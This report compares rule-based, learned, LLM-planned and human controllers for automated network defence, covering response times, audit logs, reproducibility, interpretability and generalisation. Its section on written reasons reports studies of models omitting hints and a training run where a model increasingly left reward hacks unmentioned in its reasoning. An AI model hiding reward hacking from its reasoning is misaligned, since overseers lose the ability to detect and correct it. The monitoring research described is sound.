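Some designers still consider language models too slow to consult during an attack. *Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only while training a learned controller, then discards the language model.

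### Waiting for people

Human response times are usually in minutes or hours. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners. A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that handles an organisation's security alerts. The median wait before an analyst picks up an alert is 23 minutes, and the median investigation takes about another 45. The means are 55 and 75 minutes, so an average alert takes more than two hours. The average organisation leaves about 28% of its alerts uninvestigated. The survey comes from Prophet Security, which sells AI for this work and benefits from making manual investigation look slow.

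Requiring approval can make a fast controller wait for a person. Among the surveyed teams that already use AI, 57% require a person to review every verdict before closing an alert. In 44%, the AI recommends actions and a person carries them out, while 30% let the AI carry out low-risk actions alone. In a simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), the median time to contain an attack was 28.7 minutes when a person reviewed every alert and 8.9 minutes with automatic containment, but the automatic version contained fewer attacks.

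Approval can be much quicker when somebody is already watching. In Vallabhaneni and colleagues' system, a learned policy chooses how to investigate, a language model explains the recommendation, a second model checks the evidence, and a person clicks to approve. The whole cycle took a median of 6.3 seconds. That leaves little time to read the explanation, so the figure is a poor guide to how long a careful decision would take at 3 a.m.

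The time a person needs also depends on how easily they can check the machine's work. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an LLM assistant in a university's security operations center that investigated alerts and drafted reports. At first it presented its search results as text, and one analyst insisted on repeating the searches by hand, which removed most of the benefit. The developers then attached screenshots of the original pages. Analysts used the assistant for three tickets in the four weeks before this change and for 105 in the two months after it.

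Similar delays occur outside security. *Agentic Observability* (2026) measured diagnosis times for alerts from Adobe's e-commerce systems over 12 weeks. Engineers who knew the systems took 18.4 minutes on average, and support analysts who covered all of them took 33.2. With an LLM agent the average was 2.3 minutes. People spent much of their time searching logs and documentation, which software can do quickly. An LLM-planned controller can therefore be much slower than a learned policy and still be much faster than a person.

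The table uses these measurements to estimate roughly how long each controller would take to isolate PC-7. It assumes that the alert takes 2.5 seconds to appear, the isolation command takes 5 seconds, the language model needs ten calls of 0.94 seconds each, and a request for approval waits as long as an ordinary alert.

| Controller | Observing | Deciding | Waiting for a person | Executing | Longest part |
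|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 2.5 s | Under 0.001 s | None | 5 s | Executing |
| Learned | 2.5 s | 0.006 s | None | 5 s | Executing |
| LLM-planned | 2.5 s | 9.4 s | None | 5 s | Deciding |
| LLM-planned with approval | 2.5 s | 9.4 s | 23 min | 5 s | Waiting |
| Person | 2.5 s | 45 min | 23 min | 5 s | Deciding |

Which part takes longest depends on the task. If the language model requests a ten-minute recording of PC-7's traffic, as in the earlier example, observing takes far longer than deciding. If the action is to reinstall a server, execution may take longest, even when a person makes the decision.

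### How quickly intruders move

Whether these times are fast enough depends partly on how quickly the intruder moves. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another machine. For criminal intruders in 2025, it reports an average of 29 minutes and a fastest case of 27 seconds. ReliaQuest's *threat actors achieve lateral movement in as little as 4 minutes* (2026), from another security company, reports a similar average of 34 minutes, but its fastest case took 4 minutes.

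If the alert comes as soon as the intruder enters, all three automatic controllers in the table can isolate PC-7 well within 29 minutes. An analyst who picks up the alert after 23 minutes has six minutes left to investigate. In the 27-second case, the LLM-planned controller would finish with about ten seconds left, while a person would almost certainly be too late.

ReliaQuest also says that organisations can contain threats within 4 minutes using automation, compared with up to 16 hours by hand. These figures don't show how much time a typical organisation would save, because they compare a good automated result with a very bad manual one, and ReliaQuest sells the automation.

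Defenders face other deadlines besides breakout. In one 2026 intrusion described by CrowdStrike, a criminal group stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on investigations by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, covers cases where one criminal group breaks in and hands its access to another. The median time before the hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. Hand-offs occurred in only 9% of the 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, and a hand-off is not yet theft or damage. Still, a seemingly minor alert can become serious before anybody has read it.

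Many intruders also stay hidden for a long time. Kutscher gives a median dwell time (the time before the victim learns of the intrusion) of 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage. In these cases, nearly all the delay comes from observing. If the alert arrives two weeks late, a controller that decides in milliseconds has almost no advantage over one that takes an hour.

### Preparation time

Preparation happens before the controller handles its first event, so it doesn't count towards response time. Preparation becomes urgent when the network or the attacker changes and the old preparation no longer fits.

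A few condition-action rules take little time to write, but someone still has to tune them. Vallabhaneni and colleagues set their login threshold to catch the bursts in recorded attacks but ignore bursts from scheduled jobs. Full action models take longer to write, which is one reason MITRE dropped the planner that depended on them.

Learned controllers need a great deal of practice in a simulator. According to a comment in KEEP's training program, cited by Rice and colleagues, improvement stops at around 50,000 episodes, or 25 million steps at 500 steps per episode. If each step took about 0.045 seconds, as in the experiments by Castro and colleagues, the practice would take 13 days in one copy of the simulator, or about 12.5 hours in 25 parallel copies. Updating the policy would take additional time. Simpler tasks need less practice, and Martinez and colleagues trained for only 300,000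 steps in two earlier CAGE contests.

An organisation might also have to train several policies and keep the best, because scores can vary between training runs. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times with different random starting points, for as many updates as the comment suggests, and got final scores of −317, −219 and −190. The organisation might have to repeat this work when its network changes. Doppalapudi and colleagues trained their learned controller separately for each of three network sizes, but used the same language models on all three without further training.

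An LLM-planned controller still needs tools, a prompt and tests. Castro and colleagues had to translate the simulator's data into text and define every action. When they left out the definition of "Remove", the model treated the action as disconnecting a machine, but it deletes malicious processes. Making the whole system dependable can be harder than writing the first prompt. In the survey Kohgadai reports, 72% of organisations using AI in their security operations centre had tried to build their own tools, and 46% of those had abandoned them, replaced them or never put them into use.

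Preparing people takes months. The university SOC in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* offered its assistant only to more experienced analysts because newer staff might miss the assistant's mistakes. Those analysts had all worked there for at least six months.

### When decision speed doesn't matter

Faster decisions save little time when actions are slow. If a controller needs n actions, and each takes d seconds to choose and e seconds to execute, the whole task takes

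T = n(d + e)

A slower controller that needs fewer actions therefore finishes first when

n_slow / n_fast < (d_fast + e) / (d_slow + e)

A learned controller takes an estimated 0.006 seconds per decision, and an LLM takes an estimated 0.94 seconds. When each action takes a minute, the LLM finishes first if it needs less than about 98.5% as many actions as the learned controller. When each action takes a hundredth of a second, the LLM finishes first only if it needs less than about 1.7% as many. Long scans and reinstallations are close to the first case, and rapid password guesses are close to the second.

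Suppose a walking robot's motors need a new command every 5 milliseconds to keep it upright. They would need 188 commands in the 0.94 seconds that a language model takes to make one decision. The model could choose which room the robot should go to, but a much faster controller would have to move its legs.

A slow controller can also decide while an earlier action is still running. Rice and colleagues tested this in CAGE 4 by adding a scripted supervisor to two teams of learned defenders, KEEP and H-MARL. The supervisor could see which machines the intruder had compromised and ordered the defenders to restore them. When it sent orders immediately, only 60.5% took effect with KEEP and 35.8% with H-MARL, mostly because the simulator discarded orders sent to busy defenders.

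Waiting until a defender was free before deciding raised the average score by 173 points for KEEP and 316 for H-MARL, against an attacker that concentrated on disruption. Part of this gain came from the supervisor's 32-step pause after every order, including discarded ones. In another version, the supervisor decided while the defender was busy and saved the order until it was free. Compared with waiting to decide, this made no detectable difference for KEEP and lowered H-MARL's score by about 30 points, in a setting where H-MARL alone lost more than 800. A controller can therefore use the time during a long action to decide on the next one, though the situation may change before the order takes effect.

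## Can an outsider find out what the agent did and why?

Suppose the bookkeeper arrives in the morning, finds PC-7 cut off from the network, and misses the payroll deadline. The office asks an outside auditor to find out what the agent did, whether it would do the same again, what caused its choice, and whether anyone could have proved beforehand how it would behave. Answering one of these questions may not help with the others. For example, a complete log of a neural network's actions doesn't show why the network chose them.

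### What did the agent do?

Whether an outsider can find out what an agent did and why depends more on the log than on the type of controller. Ordinary software carries out each action and can record it, whether rules, a trained policy or a language model chose it. For example, the program that runs a language model's tool calls can save each request, its time and its result. This record is more reliable than the model's own summary at the end of a job, because the model doesn't write the record.

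Tool logs still have gaps. One call may start a script that takes a hundred actions. An agent with administrator rights may also be able to alter a log on a machine it controls, so the auditor needs a copy stored elsewhere. People leave less complete records, because a computer can save the commands an administrator types but not a phone call to the bookkeeper or an unplugged cable.

An accurate log can also mislead by omission, as Rice and colleagues showed in their audit of CAGE 4. They first reproduced the published results of two learned defenders. KEEP averaged −191 in their tests (−194 as published), and H-MARL averaged −131 (−130 as published). They also built a recorder that captured the orders each agent received, what the simulator did, and which machines the intruder actually controlled.

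When the simulator discards an order to a busy agent, it gives no error message. It also deducts one point from the team's score for every restore order, including those it discards, a penalty that the contest's reward tables don't list. The standard log shows a discarded order as "Sleep", so an auditor would conclude that the agent had chosen to wait.

KEEP and H-MARL normally avoid the problem by checking whether an agent is busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL's check, its average score fell from −136 to −282, even though the simulator carried out the same actions at every step of all 100 episodes. The entire loss came from about 146 restore orders per episode that never ran. KEEP lost about 100 points in the same test, nearly all for the same reason.

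The audit also tested a written rule that ordered a restore whenever it detected a compromised machine and otherwise used KEEP's choice. With this rule, the recovery precision (the share of restores that ran on a machine the intruder held) was 65.2%, compared with 45.6% for KEEP alone. But the rule scored −520 on average, while KEEP scored −187, and it beat KEEP in only one of 100 episodes. It sent about 402 restore orders per episode, of which only about 74 ran.

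Rice and colleagues then made the rule wait until an agent was free. The simulator carried out the same actions as before, but the score rose by 327 points, which left no detectable difference from KEEP. The original score was low because it included penalties for orders that never ran. The rule could also read the simulator's true state, which no real defender can do.

The researchers drew some wrong conclusions before they noticed the discarded orders. One was that H-MARL was much harder to supervise than KEEP. When it directed KEEP, the scripted supervisor described earlier recovered 48.7% of the extra damage from a more disruptive attacker, compared with only 14.0% when it directed H-MARL. This gap arose mostly because H-MARL's agents were busier. Once the supervisor waited for free agents, it recovered 67.3% with KEEP and 58.7% with H-MARL, which are too close to establish a difference.

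Precision depends on whether a restore counts as correct when the machine had raised an alert since its last cleaning, or only when the intruder held the machine. KEEP's precision was 71.6% by the first definition and 45.6% by the second. At least 26% of its restores were therefore wasted on machines with an alert but no intruder, though they may have been reasonable given what KEEP had seen. The 71.6% may be somewhat too high, because the researchers reconstructed it from observations that included echoes of each agent's own last action.

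When a machine's state is read also matters. Rice and colleagues first calculated KEEP's precision as below 1% because they had read each machine's state after the restore finished, when every successfully restored machine was clean.

A log has to record what the controller ordered, what the system carried out, and the actual conditions at the time. An auditor needs both the orders and the executed actions to see which orders failed, and needs the conditions to judge whether an action was justified. The log should also include what the controller observed, so that the auditor can tell whether a mistake came from poor judgment or bad information.

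For PC-7, these entries would be the order to isolate it, the firewall's confirmation, and the later discovery that NightSave was a legitimate backup program. A simulator provides the true state of the network at every step, but on a live network somebody usually has to work it out afterwards, so the office should keep the traffic recording and a copy of PC-7's memory.

The audit covers one simulator and two learned defenders, and its supervisor was a script rather than a person. Other systems may not penalize failed orders. Still, orders and actions can differ wherever commands take time or can fail, as in most real networks.

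### Would it do the same again?

An auditor can normally reproduce a rule-based controller's behavior exactly by recreating both its observations and its memory. Memory matters because a finite-state controller, for instance, may respond differently to a second identical alert. Planners with a time limit are a partial exception, because a slower computer may search fewer plans before time runs out.

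Many learned controllers, including KEEP, have stochastic policies, so they choose partly at random. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP four times on the same 100 episodes, changing only the random numbers behind its choices. They then divided the variation in the scores into two parts. The standard deviation between different episodes was 21.03 points, and the standard deviation between repeats of the same episode was 59.39 points. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the share from KEEP's own random choices was

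59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) ≈ 0.889

or 88.9%, with an uncertainty range of 71.6% to 99.8%. This share includes the different ways the attacker and simulated employees responded to KEEP's choices. Even averaged over 100 episodes, two runs of the identical policy differed by as much as 14.9 points. The contest's top two entries were only 4.65 points apart, so if their scores vary as much as KEEP's, their order could easily be luck.

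Making KEEP always take its most probable action would remove this randomness, but it lowers the average score from −187 to −552. Saving the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws, works better. The contest's evaluation script fixed the seed for the network but not for the policy. After Rice and colleagues fixed both, a short test printed the same results on two machines.

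Language models also draw their words at random unless the operator turns this off, and even then the same prompt may produce different answers. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the company Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times with random drawing turned off and got 80 different answers. A server processes requests in groups, and the size of the group can slightly change the rounding in its arithmetic. That can change one word, and every later word depends on it. He rewrote the relevant software and got 1,000 identical answers.

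Customers of a hosted model usually can't make this change, and the provider may withdraw the model before an audit begins. The auditor can still repeat the task many times and report how often each action occurs. For example, a report that the agent isolates PC-7 in 83 of 100 runs is more informative than the result of a single rerun.

An investigator can't test a person's decision by repeating it under the same conditions, because the person remembers the incident and knows how it ended. Presenting similar cases months apart gives a rough idea of whether someone would decide the same way again, and people are fairly inconsistent. The 2016 article *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman and three co-authors, describes software developers who estimated the time for the same task on two separate days. Their estimates differed by 71% on average.

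### What caused the choice?

With written rules, the auditor can find the rule that applied and the facts that triggered it. For example, rule 1 isolated PC-7 because it had raised an alert and was sending large files. The auditor can check a classical planner's plan in a similar way, since each step supplies something that a later step or the goal requires.

Tracing gets harder when rules affect each other. The office's third rule reboots any machine that has stopped responding. But an isolated machine can't answer the monitoring software, so the controller may isolate PC-7 under rule 1 and then immediately reboot it, erasing the evidence in its memory, although no single rule calls for that sequence. Somebody would have to check 6 pairs of rules in a set of four and 499,500 in a set of a thousand, and some problems arise only when three or more rules interact. Avishai Wool's 2004 study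 of 37 corporate firewalls, *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, found more mistakes in more complex sets of rules.

A learned controller has no rules to read. KEEP's decisions come from about 476,000 parameters, and no single parameter encodes a rule such as "isolate machines that send large files". The auditor can still test one suspected cause at a time, for instance by removing the large files from a saved observation and rerunning the policy, but this doesn't explain the policy as a whole.

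Researchers try to explain a learned policy's behavior in general by extracting a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. They run the policy many times, record what it observed and did, and fit a tree that predicts its actions. Fidelity is the share of decisions on which the tree and the policy agree.

A tree that copies the policy closely may be too big to read. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that deeper trees of one type perform more like the original network but are harder to interpret. A tree with 5 yes-or-no questions in a row can have 32 endings, while one with 15 can have 32,768. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) measures readability by the number of endings and describes a method that repeatedly cuts branches to reduce it.

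Counting a decision tree's endings doesn't measure whether a reader understands what its branches test. *ReShap* (2026), which compares decision trees with simpler formulas as copies of learned policies, also asked people four questions about a tree, giving them values for "Feature 2", "Feature 4" and "Feature 12". Someone could follow every branch correctly and still not know what the policy was responding to. Trees for network defence would probably be easier to understand, as long as their inputs were facts like "sending large files".

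A tree can also perform well without explaining the policy. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) extracted simpler controllers from networks trained on Atari games. In *RoadRunner*, one tree scored better than the network it came from but agreed with it on only 54.7% of decisions. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a simple formula agreed with its network on 82.9% of decisions but played badly, presumably because some disagreements came at important moments.

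An auditor who uses the tree to explain what the network did should check how closely the tree matches the network (its fidelity), including whether the two agree on the decision under investigation. If the tree performs well enough, the operator could deploy it in place of the network. The explanation would then be exact, because the tree would be choosing the actions.

### Can written reasons be trusted?

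An LLM-planned controller often gives a reason with each action. Castro, Campbell and colleagues collected 499 such reasons from one simulated defence. The reasons are easy to read, but they may not be what caused the actions, because the model produces both through internal calculations, only some of which appear in its text.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic study, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones, but the same method can be used to test them.

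Researchers can also test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by changing that reasoning. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) put errors into the written reasoning of 13 models as they solved mathematics problems. Arithmetic errors cut the accuracy of small models by 50 to 60%, which shows that those models relied on the text. Larger models lost less accuracy, perhaps because they noticed and corrected the errors, or because their answers depended less on the written steps. Adding unnecessary steps cut accuracy by at most 6%, even in the smallest models.

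Training can make an agent's written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking, or getting a good score without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model left 11.2% of its reward hacks unmentioned at the start of training and 36.4% by the end, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

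In a small training run where a penalty could affect the model's reasoning, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in that reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The small run didn't produce any released model, so it shows what such a penalty can do, but the percentages don't describe Gemini 4 Argon.

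Some training penalties do less harm. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* argues that the risk depends on whether the penalty conflicts with what the model needs to write to earn its other rewards. In one example, a model has to track a series of coin flips while a penalty discourages long text, and it starts using abbreviations that readers can't interpret with certainty. When the penalty doesn't conflict with the task, the reasoning stays readable.

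*Monitoring monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, argues that a model's written reasoning can be useful without reflecting its whole computation, and that it should be judged by how well a reader can use it to identify particular things about the model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* adds that this depends on the reader as well as the model, since a better monitor can detect more from the same text.

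That seems a sensible standard for catching misbehaviour, but an auditor needs to give more weight to suspicious text than to its absence. A model's written plan to delete the log is a good reason to investigate, while the auditor learns much less from finding nothing suspicious, especially when nobody knows what penalties the developer used in training.

### Do people know their own reasons?

The office could ask an administrator why they isolated PC-7, but people's accounts of their own choices can also be wrong. In a 1977 paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied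 it.

Critics have suggested that shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right and kept switching to each new pair because it seemed at least as good as the one before. Position would then have affected their choice only indirectly, and they would be less clearly wrong to deny that it had an effect.

A 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoids this objection. They showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the researchers used sleight of hand to give the person the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases, they often explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by citing a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

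The participants gave their reasons within seconds, so writing reasons down promptly doesn't solve the problem, although it prevents people from adjusting them after they learn the outcome. Choosing between faces is also very different from investigating an alert. An administrator who follows a checklist and saves the evidence at each step can probably give a better account, which the auditor can check against that evidence. The same approach works for a language model, whose stated reasons are also hypotheses to test.

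### What can anyone prove before deployment?

Testing shows how a controller behaved in the cases somebody tried. A proof covers every case within stated limits, including those nobody tried.

Simple rules are the easiest to prove things about. The office's rules depend on whether a machine has raised an alert, is sending large files, and is responding. Adding whether it is isolated gives four yes-or-no facts and 16 possible combinations. A program can check all 16 and report whether the rules ever reboot an isolated machine. If the rules depended on these facts for all twelve computers, there would be about 281 trillion combinations, and the program would need a more efficient method than checking each one. A proof about a classical planner holds only if its action models are right.

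Formal verification can prove similar claims about a small neural network. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines the basic problem as determining whether any input in a given set makes the network produce an unsafe output. A verifier can search for such an input directly or calculate limits on what the network could output.

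A tiny invented controller shows how the calculation of limits works. Its inputs are the strength of the alert, s, and the share of traffic going to unfamiliar addresses, t, both between 0 and 1. It picks whichever action has the higher score:

isolate = 3s + t

do nothing = 2 + 0.6t

The office wants proof that the controller never chooses to do nothing when s is at least 0.8. In that range, the score for isolating lies between 2.4 and 4, and the score for doing nothing lies between 2 and 2.6. Comparing these ranges is inconclusive because they overlap. However, this comparison pairs the lowest score for isolating, where t is 0, with the highest score for doing nothing, where t is 1, and t can't have both values at once.

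The verifier therefore splits the range of t in half. When t is between 0 and 0.5, isolating scores at least 2.4 and doing nothing scores at most 2.3. When t is between 0.5 and 1, isolating scores at least 2.9 and doing nothing scores at most 2.6. Isolating scores higher in both halves, which proves the claim for every input in the range.

Real networks contain many units that respond differently above and below a threshold, and in the worst case the number of splits grows exponentially. Some tools save time by estimating. Marzari and colleagues compare methods for mapping all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds (about an hour and three quarters). RF-ProVe, a probabilistic method, took 0.3 seconds and covered 90.5% of the unsafe region with an error of 0.06%. On a simulated moon landing, the approximate methods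 covered only about 75 to 77% of the unsafe region.

Most of these tools check one decision at a time. A policy can make an acceptable choice at every step and still reach a bad outcome, so a stronger proof has to cover the policy and its environment over many steps. That requires a model of the environment, which for a network defender includes the intruder. According to Marzari and colleagues, it is still an open problem to verify teams of agents, policies with memory, and Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. CAGE 4 presents both difficulties, a team of agents and an opponent. KEEP also draws its actions at random, so proving that isolation has the highest score wouldn't guarantee that KEEP chooses it.

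Nobody can currently give a proof of this kind for a large language model's plans, let alone for a person's decisions. The alternative is to test many cases and estimate the risk. If a controller passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 clean tests put it below about 1%. The estimate holds only when later situations resemble the tests, and an intruder will try to create situations that differ from them.

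## How well does each cope with conditions it was not built for?

Conditions can change in three ways. A controller may face a new instance of a known problem, an opponent who changes behaviour, or a task that nobody described to it. In the office, these could be four extra computers, an intruder who logs in slowly enough to avoid the alarm, and an insurer who wants proof by noon that no client data left the network. A controller that copes with one of these may fail at the others, and each type of controller needs something different in order to adapt:

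| Controller | New instance | Opponent who changes behaviour | Task nobody described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Often nothing, if the rules apply to any machine | New rules | New rules, or new goals and action models |
| Learned | Nothing if its design allows for the change, otherwise retraining | Retraining against the new behaviour | New rewards, usually new actions, and retraining |
| LLM-planned | An updated description in the prompt | New text in the prompt, unless the model works it out | New instructions, and perhaps new tools |
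| Person | A briefing | Instruction or experience | An explanation of the goal, and time to learn |

Rewriting a prompt is much quicker than retraining a policy, but it may be less effective, because a model given the new text can still produce bad actions. Somebody also has to notice that conditions have changed, because a learned policy with frozen parameters keeps producing actions whether or not they still make sense.

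### A different network

The clearest early test is *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022), by the Apple team that placed second in CAGE Challenge 2. It tested six learned defenders, without retraining, on altered versions of the contest's network. Each part of a defender's input described one property of one machine, so the defenders had learned about individual machines rather than kinds of machine.

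The researchers' best defender, in which 37 policies voted on each action, lost 57 points on the original network. It lost 166 when they swapped the names and operating systems of four office computers, 172 when they did the same with two servers, and 71 when they kept the machines the same but added routes between them.

A simple rule that restored machines after alerts scored within a few percent of its original result on all three networks. It did better than the learned defenders on the adaptability ratio, but its original result was a loss of 824 points, while no learned defender lost more than 256 on an altered network.

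Wolk and colleagues consider the swapped machines unlikely in practice, since an organisation usually knows what its machines are. Missing a few routes is a more realistic mistake, and it did less damage. One defender did slightly better than before, and the worst affected lost 43% more.

Later designs are meant to avoid learning about individual machines. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) represents the network as a graph and applies the same calculation to every machine and its neighbours. Shuffling the order of all the machines changed the scores of its two flexible designs by less than 2%. A third design, which used the graph but gave each machine a fixed position in its input, fell from −57 to −1,951, close to the score of about −1,999 for choosing actions at random.

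The two flexible designs did only slightly worse than the contest's winner on the original network, losing 60 and 62 points compared with the winner's 55. They also handled one extra machine, which a policy with fixed inputs can't accept. Both had trouble when the researchers added eight machines to a network of 13.

CAGE Challenge 4 generated a new layout for every episode, which made this ability more important. The graph-based defender finished fifth, the highest place for any entry without hand-written strategies. The four entries above it therefore used some hand-written rules, which can apply to any number of machines without training.

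*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) describes a learned defender that compresses the state of the network into 70 numbers, however many machines there are. It then picks one of five general actions, such as reinstalling the most compromised machine, and a written rule finds that machine. One trained defender could protect parts of the network with different sizes and layouts, and it performed as well as ordinary learned defenders. But when several machines look equally suspicious, the rule picks the first one listed, and the learned policy cannot affect that choice.

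Operators may also want a defender to protect some machines more than others. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) compares two ways to do this. Adjusting the policy's choices at run time worked on networks of 16 to 61 machines, but putting the priorities into the training reward failed on the larger ones.

### A different attacker

Wolk and colleagues also changed the attacker. The contest's Meander attacker takes over each part of the network before moving to the next, and never attacks a machine it has already broken into. Their version can attack any machine it knows about, so it wastes turns on machines it already controls. It did less damage to an undefended network, which lost 794 points instead of 972.

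Five of the six learned defenders lost more points to the new attacker, even though it was weaker. The best lost 27 points instead of 19, and another lost 38 instead of 23. This was probably because the new attacker returned to machines the defenders had already cleaned, which no attacker had done in their training. The learned defenders still did far better than the restore rule, which lost 175 points.

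King and colleagues made an even smaller change, giving each attacker a 50% chance of doing nothing on any turn. In the worst case, the CAGE 2 winner's loss grew by 1,982%, to about 21 times its original size. That defender had a separate policy for each of the contest's two attackers, Meander and B-Line, which heads straight for the most important server. It used a hand-written method to decide which one it faced, and when Meander slowed down, it chose the policy meant for B-Line. The policies may therefore have been less fragile than the method for choosing between them.

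McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of reinforcement learning in security, tested the effect of the attacker more systematically. They trained defenders in MiniCAGE, a version of the CAGE 2 task, against one attacker or both. These are the average scores, where zero is perfect:

| Trained against | Tested against B-Line | Tested against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| B-Line | −19.0 | −104.1 |
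| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 |

Training a defender against both attackers protected it from the worst results of meeting an unfamiliar attacker, but it did worse against each attacker than the specialist trained for that attacker. When the test mixed the two attackers, the defender trained against both lost 60.2 points and the B-Line specialist lost 61.4, a difference too small to matter.

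Even the order of moves can matter. Attackers and defenders don't take turns on a live network, but in MiniCAGE they do, and the defender normally goes first. A defender trained this way lost 17 points in the usual order and 73 when the attacker went first. One trained with the attacker going first lost 16 points in that order and 21 in the usual one, so it had learned a strategy that worked for both.

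Some designs transfer better than the MiniCAGE defenders. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) reports that a defender trained only against Meander lost about 16 points against B-Line, and one trained only against B-Line lost about 21 against Meander. These results come from a different version of the task, so they don't show exactly how much better the design transfers.

But both attackers pursue the same basic goal. A change of goal can be harder to handle. The two main CAGE 4 defenders lost about six times as much when Rice and colleagues made the attacker focus on disruption. Retraining can help once someone has identified the new behaviour. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026), retrained defenders improved against attackers with new actions and still coped with the original ones.

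Many studies never run tests like these. McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 prominent papers from 2018 to 2025 for 11 common problems and found an average of 5.8 per paper. In 23 papers, the researchers did not account for changing conditions in their task, and in 13 more they accounted for them only partly. Most often, they assumed the other side would keep behaving the same way. The survey also found that 27 papers relied wholly or partly on oversimplified environments.

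One of the survey's experiments shows how a simplified test can hide a learned attacker's weakness. The attacker tried to slip database commands into web forms. On sites that didn't filter what visitors typed, it found about 89% of the vulnerabilities, whether or not it had trained with filters. On sites with filters, it found 41% if it had trained with them and 30% if it hadn't.

Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production that learned its responses through reinforcement learning, so the evidence on how such defenders adapt comes almost entirely from simulators and small test networks.

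### FOE-Dreamer: learning on the network itself

Moving from a simulator to real software also changes an agent's conditions. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which policies trained in CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE contests, succeeded only 66% of the time on a matching emulated network. The paper's own defender avoids this change by training on the emulated network from the start.

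The network had eight machines running real software, including two public web servers, a database and three workstations. Scripted users browsed, logged in and copied files, and this activity could look much like an intrusion. Every five seconds, the defender could isolate a machine, reboot it, record more of its activity, plant a decoy, or wait. It lost points when the attacker made progress and when its own actions interrupted users.

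The defender faced one of two scripted attackers and didn't know which. The "Avoidant" attacker leaves a machine at the first sign of a decoy, while the "Enticed" attacker tolerates suspicious signs if the target looks valuable.

Practice on real machines is slow. Eight copies of the network, each allowing one decision every five seconds, can supply at most about 415,000 decisions in three days, whereas KEEP's training takes about 25 million steps to level off. FOE-Dreamer therefore learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next, and does most of its practice on those predictions. The world model separates the effects of the defender's actions from ordinary user activity. A second neural network estimates from recent alerts what the attacker is likely to do.

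After three days of training on one graphics processor, the average losses over a 100-step episode were:

| Defender | Avoidant attacker | Enticed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | 48 | 38 |
| Rainbow, a standard learning method | 102 | 76 |
| IQN, a standard learning method | 118 | 84 |
| Expert rule | 138 | 88 |
| Random actions | 152 | 242 |
| Doing nothing | 178 | 285 |

The expert rule planted a decoy on a public server and a fake file on an internal one. It isolated any machine that triggered either or raised a serious alert. If the alerts stopped, it rebooted the machine once. The rule was reasonable, but FOE-Dreamer had trained against these exact attackers. An expert who spent three days adjusting the rule against them might have narrowed the gap.

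The researchers also tested FOE-Dreamer with parts removed. Without the separation of user activity, it lost 62 and 48 points. Without the attacker predictions as well, it lost 78 and 58, which was still better than Rainbow. Practising on a world model therefore accounts for slightly less than half of the advantage over Rainbow, if the two are otherwise comparable. FOE-Dreamer also had help that Rainbow and IQN did not. The test network gave it the attacker's true actions and targets during training, though not when it chose its actions.

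The result is good evidence that a learned controller can be trained for a realistic network in days, but not that it can handle a new attacker, because it trained against both attackers. Du and Kiekintveld say they haven't shown transfer to other attackers or to attackers that learn, and they leave networks of 50 or more machines for later work.

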